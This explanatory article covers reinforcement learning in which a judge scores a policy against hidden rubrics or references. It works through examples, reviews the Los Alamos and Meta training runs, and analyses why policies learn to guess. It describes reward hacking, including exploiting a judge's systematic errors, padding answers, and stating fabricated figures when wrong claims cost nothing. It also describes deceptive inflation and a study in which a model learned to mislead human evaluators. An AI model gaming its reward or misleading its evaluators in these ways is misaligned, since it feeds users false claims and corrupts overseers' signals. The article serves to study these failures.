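# Reward hacking when a judge with hidden reference material scores a policy that cannot see it

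## How a judge with hidden reference material trains a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, on scores instead of examples to copy. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic or code, a short program can compute the reward by checking a number or running a test. No such program exists for a medical explanation or a research plan, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to score the responses.

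A judge that relies on its own knowledge may be wrong about the same things as the policy. One remedy is to give the judge material to check responses against, such as the correct answer, a source document or a patient's file. Often the judge also gets a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that one prompt. The policy sees none of this. Such material is a hidden reference, and a judge that scores with it is a grounded judge. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) compares this setup to an examiner with an answer key.

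A task instance is a triple (x, g, R), where x is the prompt, g is the grounding (evidence such as a passage or a reference solution), and R is the rubric. The policy receives only x and writes a response y. The judge receives x, g, R and y. Training updates the policy, while the judge's parameters stay frozen.

### One training step

Suppose x is the question "Why does a lithium-ion battery deliver less in the cold?", and g is a page on cold-weather battery tests. The rubric R has three criteria, each starting from the words "the response":

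- explains that cold slows the movement of ions and raises the cell's internal resistance (weight 1.0);
- states that most of the lost capacity comes back on warming (weight 0.7);
- warns that charging below freezing can deposit lithium metal inside the cell (weight 0.3).

The weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses them for criteria labelled essential, important and optional. The total weight W is 2.0.

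The policy first writes a group of responses to the same question, here four. The judge then goes through the rubric for each one and awards every criterion a score s between zero and that criterion's weight. Adding the scores and dividing by the total weight gives the normalised reward:

r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / W

where M is the number of criteria. The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so that a prompt with ten criteria does not outweigh a prompt with three.

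A raw reward of 0.5 does not reveal much, since it might be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm in most of this work, therefore compares each response with its siblings. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with a simple rule: take the reward, subtract the group's average, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage. Bhattarai and colleagues subtract the average of the *other* responses instead, leaving out the one they are scoring:

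A = (r − b) / (σ + δ)

Here b is the average reward of the other responses, σ is the standard deviation of the whole group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numbers for the four battery answers are as follows.

| Response | Criteria met | Points | Reward | Reward minus others' average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow ions, and the capacity returns on warming | essential, important | 1.7 | 0.85 | +0.63 | +1.93 |
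| B: slow ions, nothing more | essential | 1.0 | 0.50 | +0.17 | +0.51 |
| C: blames self-discharge, but warns about charging | optional | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.30 | −0.91 |
| D: the electrolyte freezes solid and ruins the battery | none | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.52 |

Leaving a response out of its own baseline multiplies every advantage by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. This increases the magnitude of each advantage by a third with four responses, but only by about 3% with the 32 that the Los Alamos group sampled per question, so the choice hardly matters at that scale.

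Finally, the algorithm updates the policy by raising the probability of every token (word fragment) in A and B and lowering it for C and D, in proportion to each response's advantage. It also caps how far a single step can move any token's probability, and penalises the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Then the next batch begins. In the Los Alamos run, each batch held 64 questions, so each step required 2,048 responses and as many calls to the judge.

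The policy receives only one number per response, without g or any indication of which criterion it missed. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This is a large part of the case for rubrics over a right-or-wrong verdict, because partial credit can rank a group in which no response is fully right. But the ranking is only as good as the weights. A response that met the two lesser criteria and missed the essential one would earn 0.50, the same as B. The reward can also only select among responses that the policy already produces. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) makes this limit central to its account of what training transfers.

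### What the judge holds

In the simplest case, the hidden reference is a short answer. Yue and Vance trained models with seven and eight billion parameters to answer trivia questions from memory or to abstain. In some runs, a judge read the reference answer before accepting or rejecting the model's answer. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. This is close to a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, which is how Gunjal and colleagues describe any task with one checkable answer.

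A rubric can also be the entire hidden reference. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of a set of published papers. The policy saw only the goal and had to write a research plan. One goal asked for a framework that rewrites software documentation so that language models can use the tools better. About half of its criteria repeated constraints already in the goal, such as full automation. The rest came from what the researchers had done in the paper, such as including a mechanism to keep the exploration of each tool diverse. A policy can meet the repeated criteria by reading the goal carefully, but to meet the others it has to think of what a good researcher would include, or include it by chance.

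Source passages contain more detail. Bhattarai and colleagues started from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and had a large model write a question and a rubric of five to ten criteria for each passage. A smaller model then judged responses using the passage and rubric. This keeps costs down because the rubrics are written only once, while judging happens at every training step. They prompted the judge to act as a strict academic evaluator, listed the required elements of each criterion, and required scores in a fixed format. If the judge's output does not fit the format, the response gets zero.

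When the hidden reference is a private record, it describes a situation that the policy can investigate. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a doctor agent at Google on conversations with simulated patients. One of them, Wendi, has swollen lips and takes "a blood pressure pill", which she names only if the doctor asks. The name matters because one common class of blood pressure drug can cause this kind of swelling. An automated rater scores the whole encounter with a rubric built on the scenario's data. The policy starts without Wendi's file but can recover part of it by asking, and asking well is much of the skill being trained. In a similar baseline from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), an agent writes down what it believes before each action, and a judge checks those claims against a description of the true hidden state that only the judge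 receives.

### Who has the evidence

Showing reference material only to the judge is one of four ways to distribute evidence between policy and judge, and results from one do not necessarily apply to another.

In the first case, the policy has the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages on the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages did not settle the cost. A judge that read only this answer found no fault with it in three runs. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the answer because one of them stated a price range per square foot. The pattern also held on a collection of human-labelled claims, where three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The worst judge with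 the sources beat the best judge without them, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of ten or more.

When neither the judge nor the policy has the reference material, training can fail badly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school arithmetic problems, in a format that left no room for written reasoning. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20, because the model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right.

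| | Judge has the evidence | Judge lacks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy has the evidence** | Source checking. The judge can catch a response that contradicts its own source, as in the house example of Kumar and colleagues. | Blind review. The judge sees only the finished text and passes errors that the source would expose. |
| **Policy lacks the evidence** | Hidden reference. The judge can check details that the policy had to recall, work out or guess, as in the runs of Bhattarai and colleagues. | Mutual guesswork. The judge scores plausibility, and acceptance can rise without accuracy, as Zhou found. |

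This section covers the lower left cell. It is safer than the lower right cell because the judge has reference material to check against. But unlike in the top row, the policy may lose reward for omitting a fact it could not have known.

Giving the judge more material doesn't always help. On news summarisation, where many summaries are acceptable, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only a correct reference summary did no better than one given no reference material (0.552 against 0.565). A reference answer suits questions with one right answer, but for open-ended tasks the judge needs the source, or criteria that different good responses can all meet.

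### Why checking is the easier job

The case for training this way rests on the generation-verification gap: a model can often recognise a good response more reliably than it can write one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this gap by having a model write N responses to a prompt and choose the best. If the chosen response is better on average than a single sampled response, the model has a gap. The test used short stories written by two models, of four and eight billion parameters, with a stronger outside model deciding which story was better. The chosen story beat a single sampled story more than half the time from N = 2 onwards. The advantage grew with N and was greater for the larger model.

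The reason for the gap depends on the task. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the rule that tells good outputs from bad ones can be simpler than the procedure that produces good ones, and a learner needs fewer examples to pick up a simpler rule. For plain facts, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and found that during training the models could confirm a fact before they could supply it. They also found that with too little exposure there is no gap, because neither ability appears. For winning lottery numbers, which are barely written about, even leading commercial models never became reliable at both.

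A hidden reference lets a judge check facts it never learned, which greater intelligence alone would not. For example, a judge given the winning numbers can read them instead of having to recall them. *RLSR* (2025) makes a similar point about tools: a judge that can run code can check solutions that the policy must reach by reasoning alone. The Meta experiment is the clearest example because its judge was a frozen copy of the policy's starting point, so any advantage the judge had at the outset came from the rubric.

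So the judge can be fairly weak. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one from a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Because the model was poor at writing verdicts, they trained a small classifier to predict from its internal activations whether a response met a given criterion. A policy trained on these predictions improved from 0.232 to 0.643 on a science rubric score, while a policy trained with an ordinary judge of eight billion parameters reached 0.594. The small judge did not work entirely without a stronger model, though, because its classifier learned some of its judgement from verdicts by GPT-4o, which is much larger.

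Gunjal and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the reference. They trained a policy on health questions with a judge that scored each response from 1 to 10. Without a reference answer, the policy reached 23.9% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. It reached 31.7% when the judge could also read a reference answer during training, and 35.9% with a rubric derived from reference answers.

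If a judge's errors on separate criteria are independent, they also partly cancel in the sum. Bhattarai and colleagues show that the noise in the reward shrinks by a factor of W² / (w₁² + … + w_M²), where each w is a criterion's weight. For the battery rubric, that is 4 / 1.58, or about 2.5. As they acknowledge, the argument covers only random errors. An error that the judge makes every time does not cancel, and a policy that samples thousands of responses per step has many chances to find it.

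### Reward without competence

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure, or while lowering that quality. It requires no intent, because the algorithm reinforces outputs that score higher than others for the same prompt, whatever the reason. When Motwani and colleagues trained a story-writing policy against a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the policy before training did not consistently improve.

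The battery question illustrates the ways this can happen with a hidden reference. One is that the judge makes a mistake. Suppose it wrongly credits response D, about frozen electrolyte, with the essential criterion. D now earns 0.50 and its advantage rises from −1.52 to zero, so training no longer discourages the false claim. B's advantage falls from +0.51 to zero because D now scores higher, so training no longer reinforces B's correct answer. If the judge makes this mistake whenever an answer has a certain tone or layout, the policy will drift towards that tone or layout.

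Even a judge that makes no errors can reward a bad response if the rubric has gaps. A response that meets all three criteria and then recommends warming the battery in an oven would earn 1.0, because no criterion mentions ovens. Developers can look for judge errors by having better judges rescore the same responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures judge errors this way, using a panel of three leading models whose scores are never used in training. The panel uses the original rubric, so it wouldn't penalize the oven advice either.

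Guessing and memorising are harder to spot, because the judge and the rubric may both be sound. Suppose a fourth criterion asks for the share of capacity that the tested cell kept at −20 °C, a figure the question doesn't give. A policy that writes "about 60%" will sometimes be close enough to get credit, and unless the rubric deducts points for wrong figures, a wrong guess scores no worse than leaving the figure out. The policy may also have seen the test page before reinforcement learning began, or have learned the rewarded figure from many passes over the same question. In each case the response matches the reference and the judge can't tell that anything is wrong, but the policy has become no better at explaining batteries.

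## What a policy can learn from a reward based on evidence it cannot see

Suppose two training questions are worded identically, but the judge marks them against different source pages. The policy assigns the same probabilities to responses in both cases, so if it favours a response that suits one page, it also favours that response when the judge uses the other. Training therefore moves the policy towards responses that score best on average across the pages the judge could be using for that question.

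### The averaged reward

Let g stand for everything the judge holds beyond the prompt x, including the rubric, and let r(x, g, y) be the reward for response y. The policy gives each response a probability π(y | x), in which g does not appear. Its expected reward on the prompt is

J(x) = Σ_g P(g | x) Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, g, y)

where P(g | x) is how often the judge holds g when the prompt is x. Since π(y | x) is the same for every g, the order of the sums makes no difference, and the expression becomes

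J(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) r̄(x, y), with r̄(x, y) = Σ_g P(g | x) r(x, g, y)

The policy does best by always giving the response with the highest averaged reward, r̄. A judge without the reference could teach the same behaviour by using r̄ as the reward, but calculating r̄ would require knowing how often each reference occurs. If the judge has the reference, nobody needs to know those frequencies because the training data supply them.

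In practice most prompts come with a single reference, so the average runs over prompts that the policy cannot tell apart in the relevant respect. The policy can, however, memorise each reference after enough passes over the same prompts. Which prompts it can tell apart depends on its knowledge and skill as well as on the wording, so P(g | x) is best read as the policy's remaining uncertainty about g after it has used everything it knows and can work out.

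GRPO does not follow this average exactly. Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the updates from groups in which nearly all responses score alike, so a reference that only an occasional response matches gets more weight than its frequency would give it. Grouping does reduce noise, because all responses in a group are scored against the same g. A demanding reference lowers the whole group's scores, and subtracting the group's average removes that effect.

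Other algorithms subtract the prediction of a critic, a model trained to predict the reward. *Le Critique* (2026) gives this critic the hidden answer or rubric, which makes the policy's updates less noisy without changing the objective. According to *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), the extra information must be independent of the policy's next token, given the text so far. A reference answer meets this condition, but the policy's finished response does not. A critic that sees the response and its score can predict the reward perfectly, so the advantage is zero at every token. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) reports that early critics conditioned on the hidden state gave biased updates, and that later work removed the bias by also conditioning the critic on the policy's history.

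Human judges' feedback can also depend on context missing from the training data, such as differences in what the raters value. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference training combines those contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

### What the prompt leaves open

The more fully the prompt determines the reference, the less information the average hides. For example, the prompt might be: "A battery delivers 60 watt-hours at room temperature and 42 in the cold. What share of its capacity has it lost?" The answer in the key is 30%, which can be calculated from the prompt alone. Only one reference is compatible with the prompt, so r̄ equals r, and the policy can learn to earn the reward by reasoning, with no disadvantage from not seeing the key. The same is true of most mathematics training and of the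 criteria in the Meta rubrics that repeat constraints from the research goal.

In the earlier example, only the judge's test report gives the share of capacity that a tested cell kept at −20 °C. Suppose the reports behind such questions give 50% in a fifth of cases, 60% in half and 70% in the rest, and the judge credits only a matching figure. Answering 50%, 60% or 70% then earns an average of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.3 of the criterion's weight, so the policy that maximizes reward writes "60%" every time. This answer reflects real knowledge, since such cells do usually keep about 60%, but it presents a typical value as a measurement of one cell and is wrong half the time. "Between 50% and 70%, depending on the cell" would always be true, but would earn nothing unless the judge gave credit for ranges.

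In the same way, a policy can partly predict the remaining criteria in the Meta rubrics, which come from what the researchers did. For example, it can learn that good plans for exploring software tools tend to keep the exploration diverse. This is useful knowledge about research, but the policy may also learn to add a mechanism for diversity to plans that don't need one.

In a conversation, the policy can also reduce its uncertainty by asking questions. When the doctor agent in *ResidencyRL* asks Wendi for the name of her pill, her answer becomes part of the prompt for its next turn. If a diagnosis that depends on the drug carries a lot of weight, asking raises the averaged reward, and training can reinforce asking.

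The policy cannot predict some details at all from the prompt or its own knowledge. Suppose the rubric requires the day of the month on which the laboratory ran the test. Any day the policy names has about a one in thirty chance of matching, so training cannot improve the choice of day and can only change whether the response names one.

Language models encounter many facts of this sort. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under their theory, if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), contrasts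 these one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not force errors in this way.

### When a guess pays

Suppose that leaving a claim out earns nothing and costs nothing. Stating it earns w if it matches the reference and costs c if it does not, and it matches with probability p. The averaged reward for stating it is pw − (1 − p)c, which is positive when

p > c / (w + c)

With w = 1, three penalties give the following results.

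| Penalty c | State the claim when p exceeds | Average reward for one guess at p = 0.2 | Average reward for ten such guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.2 | −22 |

If claims that don't match carry no penalty, any claim with a chance of matching is worth stating. Ten guesses, each with a 20% chance of matching, earn two points on average, and if the guesses are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one matches. On average, the reader gets about eight false statements along with two true ones.

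The rest of the reward calculation must also preserve the penalty. If a developer subtracts points for wrong claims and then raises any negative total to zero, a wrong guess no longer lowers the score of a response that has earned no points.

The reference lets the judge catch a wrong guess, but it doesn't let the judge distinguish a right guess from knowledge. The reward r(x, g, y) depends on the prompt, the reference and the text of the response, not on how the policy arrived at that text. If one policy writes "60%" because it learned about this cell in pretraining, and another writes it because 60% is the usual figure, the judge must give both the same score. The difference appears only over many questions, where a policy that learned the answers keeps matching the reference and one that guesses matches half the time. The misses discourage guessing only if the reward penalizes them.

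Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this result for tests whose graders award 1 or 0 and always give 0 to "I don't know". The test-taker knows this but doesn't know which answers are right, so it is uncertain which grader it faces. Whatever it believes about the possible graders, abstaining is never its best response. This is because every such grader gives 1 to some response, so at least one response has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores 0. Each possible answer key corresponds to a grader, so the expected score is the averaged reward with c = 0.

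Their survey of ten popular benchmarks found nine that grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model uses a rubric to score responses from 1 to 10, but they note that "I don't know" may score below a fair response that contains fabrications. A rubric therefore doesn't remove the incentive to guess unless someone writes it to do so.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as in the table above.) Developers can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. Yue and Vance gave a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" in their trivia runs, which also sets the threshold at 0.5.

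They would also state the penalty in the prompt. This matters when the rubric is hidden, because an unseen penalty is part of g and the policy averages over it too. If half the rubrics deduct three points for a wrong figure and the others deduct nothing, the average penalty is 1.5 and the policy learns a single confidence threshold of 0.6 for answering. That threshold is too low for the questions with a penalty and too high for the rest.

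There is some direct evidence that rewarding only right answers discourages abstention. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusals by more than 80% on mathematics problems made unanswerable by missing or ambiguous information. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, much of the refusal behaviour returned, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This is encouraging, but a careful reader can tell from the prompt that these problems have no answer, whereas the prompt gives no such clue when a question is answerable and the policy does not know the answer.

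To apply a threshold there, the policy needs some internal estimate of p. Its statements about confidence look like a poor guide. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four families how sure they were of their answers. Stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36 as a signal of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, so the models expressed more confidence when they were making things up. A measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens scored 0.757. The models therefore seem to have usable information about p that their stated confidence misrepresents, and a penalty could in principle teach a policy to act on it.

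### Copying an expert who knows more

Before developers scored a policy's own answers, they mostly trained it to copy good ones, and a gap in knowledge does more damage there. Leo Gao's post *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* imagines a human demonstrator with more common sense than the model. The human seldom needs to ask a question, so the model learns to ask just as seldom, and then has to supply what the human knew. If h is the unseen information, the model's output follows

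P(y) = Σ_h P(y | h) P(h)

Sampling from the left-hand side is the same as drawing an h at random from one's prior and then acting as if one had observed it. The output doesn't show that h was a guess, which Gao considers the worst part. The problem can occur even when the model isn't missing any facts. For example, a model that is worse than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will still copy the demonstrator's habit of not using a calculator.

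John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to factual questions in his 2023 lecture *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In an example reported by the technology site The Decoder, the training data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the correct answer, "Solo". If the model never learned this in pretraining, training on the correct answer teaches it to make up answers when it doesn't know. Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy because it could teach the model when to hedge, but he also warned that human raters may lack the information needed to check a claim.

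Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, suggested something close to a grounded judge, in which a second model compares the model's own answer with a human reference. He expected made-up answers to score badly in the long run, so the policy would learn to rely on what it knows or abstain. By the threshold rule, this works only if a wrong answer scores below an abstention. Goldberg's proposed scoring meets that condition, with a high score for correct answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors. He conceded that this scoring is hard to get right.

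One reader objected that in the results for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the versions trained by imitation hallucinated less than those trained further with human feedback. Another replied that this held only at the largest size. Either way, the score came from human preferences, and raters who cannot check a fact do little to penalize a model for getting it wrong.

Research on simulated agents gives the exact difference between copying and scoring. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a student copying a better-informed expert learns the average of the expert's behaviour over everything the student cannot see:

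π_copy(y | x) = Σ_g P(g | x) π_expert(y | x, g)

The imitation gap is the discrepancy between a student and the expert it copies. A policy that copies an expert learns an average of the expert's actions, while a policy trained on a score learns to pick the action with the highest average reward. In the battery example, an expert with the test report always writes the true figure. A policy that copies it writes 50%, 60% and 70% as often as each occurs, and matches the report 38% of the time (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3²). A policy trained on the score writes 60% every time and matches half the time. With a penalty of 3, the scored policy leaves the figure out. The copying policy still includes it, because the expert never had a reason to leave it out.

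The difference can be much larger. In one game from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces several doors. The first opens only with a code and gives a reward of 1. One of the others gives 2 and the rest give −2, and their positions change from game to game. An expert who knows the good door walks through it. A student without that knowledge learns to pick at random among the uncoded doors, and with N doors in total its average reward is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), or about −0.67 with four doors. Its best option is to enter the code and get 1. A score would favour the coded door, but the agent first has to find the code by chance, and with a long code it almost never will.

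*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington et al., 2020) reports both problems in experiments. An agent must cross a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice that only the expert can see. The expert cuts across the lake and avoids the patch. The agent learned to cut across too and earned an average reward of −26.6, while walking around the lake would have earned 4. Reinforcement learning from the reward alone had the right target but did not find a good policy within the computing budget. The averaged reward determines the best possible outcome of training, but a real run may fall well short of it.

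In another of their tasks, the agent can press a button, for a small penalty, to reveal which way is safe. The expert already knows, so it never presses the button. The student copied the expert and never pressed it either, averaging −54 when 2 was possible. A doctor agent that copied a physician who had read Wendi's file would fail in the same way, because that physician has no reason to ask what the pill is called. A judge that scores the whole encounter can reward asking, which may be the strongest argument for giving private records to a judge instead of a demonstrator.

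More frequent advice from the expert does not solve this. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) considers an expert that labels every step the student takes towards a goal the student cannot see. Since the labels point to different goals in different runs, the student learns to choose a random goal at each step, which works worse than plain copying. Weihs and colleagues instead have the student copy the expert only where it could reproduce the expert's choice from its own observations, and learn from reward elsewhere. Warrington and colleagues retrain the expert so that its advice suits a student that sees less than the expert does.

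On-policy self-distillation of language models has a problem closely related to the imitation gap. The teacher is the same model as the student but has also read the solution. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this work in mathematics. The original method raised a small model's score on a 2025 competition from 36.7% to 43.9%, or about two more of the thirty questions, but scores fell by up to 17% when the method was extended to models trained for long reasoning. According to the review, a teacher that is too informative leads the student to memorise shortcuts it cannot use at test time. Mathematics should be the favourable case, because the solution follows from the problem. When the solution does not follow from the problem, the teacher's token probabilities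 convey the hidden reference itself, which is more than a judge conveys with a single score.

### When the judge lacks the evidence as well

Two theorems by Mason and Anand help separate the obstacle to honest answers that a grounded judge removes from the one it leaves in place. Mason and Anand consider the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and abstains if it doesn't. A policy that sees only the question must behave identically in both cases. To be honest with probability at least 1 − ε in each case, it would have to report the conclusion with at least that probability and also abstain with at least that probability. When ε is below a half, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so no such policy exists. This holds however much the judge knows, because the limit comes from what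 the policy can see.

Their other theorem lets the policy look up documents, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. But if checking a plausible fabrication takes more resources than the supervisor has, the supervisor observes the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward, so training receives no signal that distinguishes them. This argument fails when the judge has a hidden reference that settles the claim, because checking it then takes little effort. Mason and Anand limit their results to supervision of deployed systems and note that people preparing training data can spend longer on each example. The argument applies to training only where the judge cannot check the claim.

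*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes two ways a policy can fail when its judge has only a partial view. If the policy the judge scores highest is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of these failures compared with a policy that is. In deceptive inflation, it leads the judge to overestimate its work by more than the optimal policy would. In overjustification, it gives up real value to show the judge that its work is going well.

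It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary training, and one well-known demonstration is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at a 2025 conference, trained a model to answer questions about stories and argue for its answers. The model became more convincing to human evaluators without becoming more accurate. Critics who later reran the code found that the judge scored these arguments without seeing the story. The policy saw only the opening, which in 86 to 89% of cases was not enough to settle the answer. The judge lacked the evidence and the policy usually did too, so the policy could learn little except how to persuade.

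The original run ended near 50% accuracy, which is chance. Accuracy rose above 70% when the critics gave the full story to both the policy and the judge, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but took the evidence away again, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell did not recur. Missing evidence explains why the policy learned so little, but the original pattern seems to have also depended on the older model or the prompt.

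The original researchers replied that they had imposed the restriction deliberately, because people with little time cannot check a long article either. That fairly describes many human raters, and the critics agree that optimising for approval can reward misleading people. The critics reran only one of the paper's settings and did not repeat the human study. They gave the story to both the policy and the judge, so their rerun cannot show what would have happened if only the judge could read it.

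## Two training runs with hidden rubrics and what their gains show

Most of the evidence for hidden rubrics comes from two experiments, the Los Alamos run on technical documents and the Meta run on research plans. In both, the trained policy scored well above its starting point on prompts it had not seen in training. Its answers may have improved, but it could also have recalled the test documents, learned what its judge overrates, or written longer answers that touched on more criteria. The two experiments differ in how many of these other explanations they rule out.

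### The gains

Bhattarai and colleagues took their documents from the US government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. They instructed GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write questions that test understanding instead of surface recall. The judge was the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, and the policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers used 70% of the about 100,000 questions for training and split the rest equally between validation and a final test.

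On the test questions, the untrained policy earned 26.1% of the available reward. A copy trained to imitate answers based on the same documents earned 41.8%, and the policy trained with GRPO earned 71.7%. By this judge's scores, the GRPO policy, with eight billion parameters, came close to GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the rubrics.

The Meta run covered more subjects and produced smaller gains. Goel and colleagues trained one version of the policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 6,872 research goals extracted from papers accepted at machine learning conferences, and separate versions on goals from medical papers and from preprints in eight subjects. A plan earned credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part broke none of seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. For the final test, a jury of three commercial models (GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5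 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) graded plans with the same rubrics and guidelines. Each juror also directly compared plans from the trained and untrained policies.

| Research goals | Rubric items satisfied before training | After training | GPT-5 prefers trained plan | Gemini prefers trained plan | Claude prefers trained plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
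| Recent preprints | 27.3% | 30.6% | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Medicine | 39.6% | 45.0% | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |

Goel and colleagues report relative rubric gains of 12 to 22%, or three to six more items satisfied per hundred. They repeated the machine learning training with three smaller models, including the one used at Los Alamos, and all three improved. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.9% to 18.5%, partly because its plans started out very vague.

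Goel and colleagues also had 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compare the trained and untrained policies' plans for 100 of the test goals. Three experts assessed each goal, and each had 45 minutes per goal, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained policy's plan in 70% of these comparisons, and when all three agreed, they chose the trained plan 31 times and the untrained plan twice. The average usefulness rating rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of ten. In the conference version of the paper, Goel and colleagues add that experts preferred the trained policy to Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger commercial model, for 59.6% of goals.

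### Recalling the documents

Bhattarai and colleagues argue that because the policy never sees the passage, its success must come from "learned parameters rather than from copying the hidden passage". The policy can't copy the passage while answering, but a model's parameters also hold whatever text it has memorised. The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* describes the pretraining data as publicly available online text with a cutoff of December 2023, and the Los Alamos documents come from a public archive, so the pretraining data may include some of them. In that case, reinforcement learning could raise the score by improving the policy's recall of partly memorised details. That would be useful, but it wouldn't help with documents outside the training data.

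The split between training and test questions gives content another way to reach the policy. One document could yield several questions, and the researchers split the questions at random rather than by document. If a document yields two questions and one is in the test set, there is a 70% chance that the other is in the training set. With three questions, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 91%. Rewards on a training question could then teach the policy which terms and findings suit the test question. The effect may be small, because the dataset has about as many questions as documents and each reward is only a single number. The published scores don't show whether it is. A split by document would have, and it was feasible because every record carries a code that identifies its source document.

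It is also slightly unclear whether GRPO started from the base model or from the imitation-trained copy. Bhattarai and colleagues write that it began from the base model, but they also call the copy a "warm-start", which would normally mean that reinforcement learning continued from it. If GRPO started from the copy, the policy had already trained on answers that contained material from the documents.

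The Meta design avoids these problems for one of its test sets. Each paper supplied a single goal, and no paper appeared in both training and test. The preprints in the test set date from August and September 2025, after the release of the models under study, so the untrained policy cannot have read them. The jury's scores rose anyway. (The medical goals are less secure, because some of those papers date from as early as March 2023.)

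The policy trained on medical papers did best on the new preprints, satisfying 32.1% of rubric items and beating even the policy trained on the previous year's preprints. Goel and colleagues think this may be because preprints aren't peer reviewed and so vary in quality. The training therefore taught something about research plans in general, which could be better planning or a writing style that language models reward in any field. Testing on new papers can't distinguish between the two, because both would carry over.

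### Pleasing the judge

At Los Alamos, GPT-OSS-20B provided the training reward, the scores for choosing the final version of the policy, and the test results. Testing on new questions can show whether the policy only learned answers to the old ones, but not whether it picked up a habit that this judge overrates on every question. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They had no human ratings and no judge from another model family. They also report a single training run, so the size of the gain might differ in a second run.

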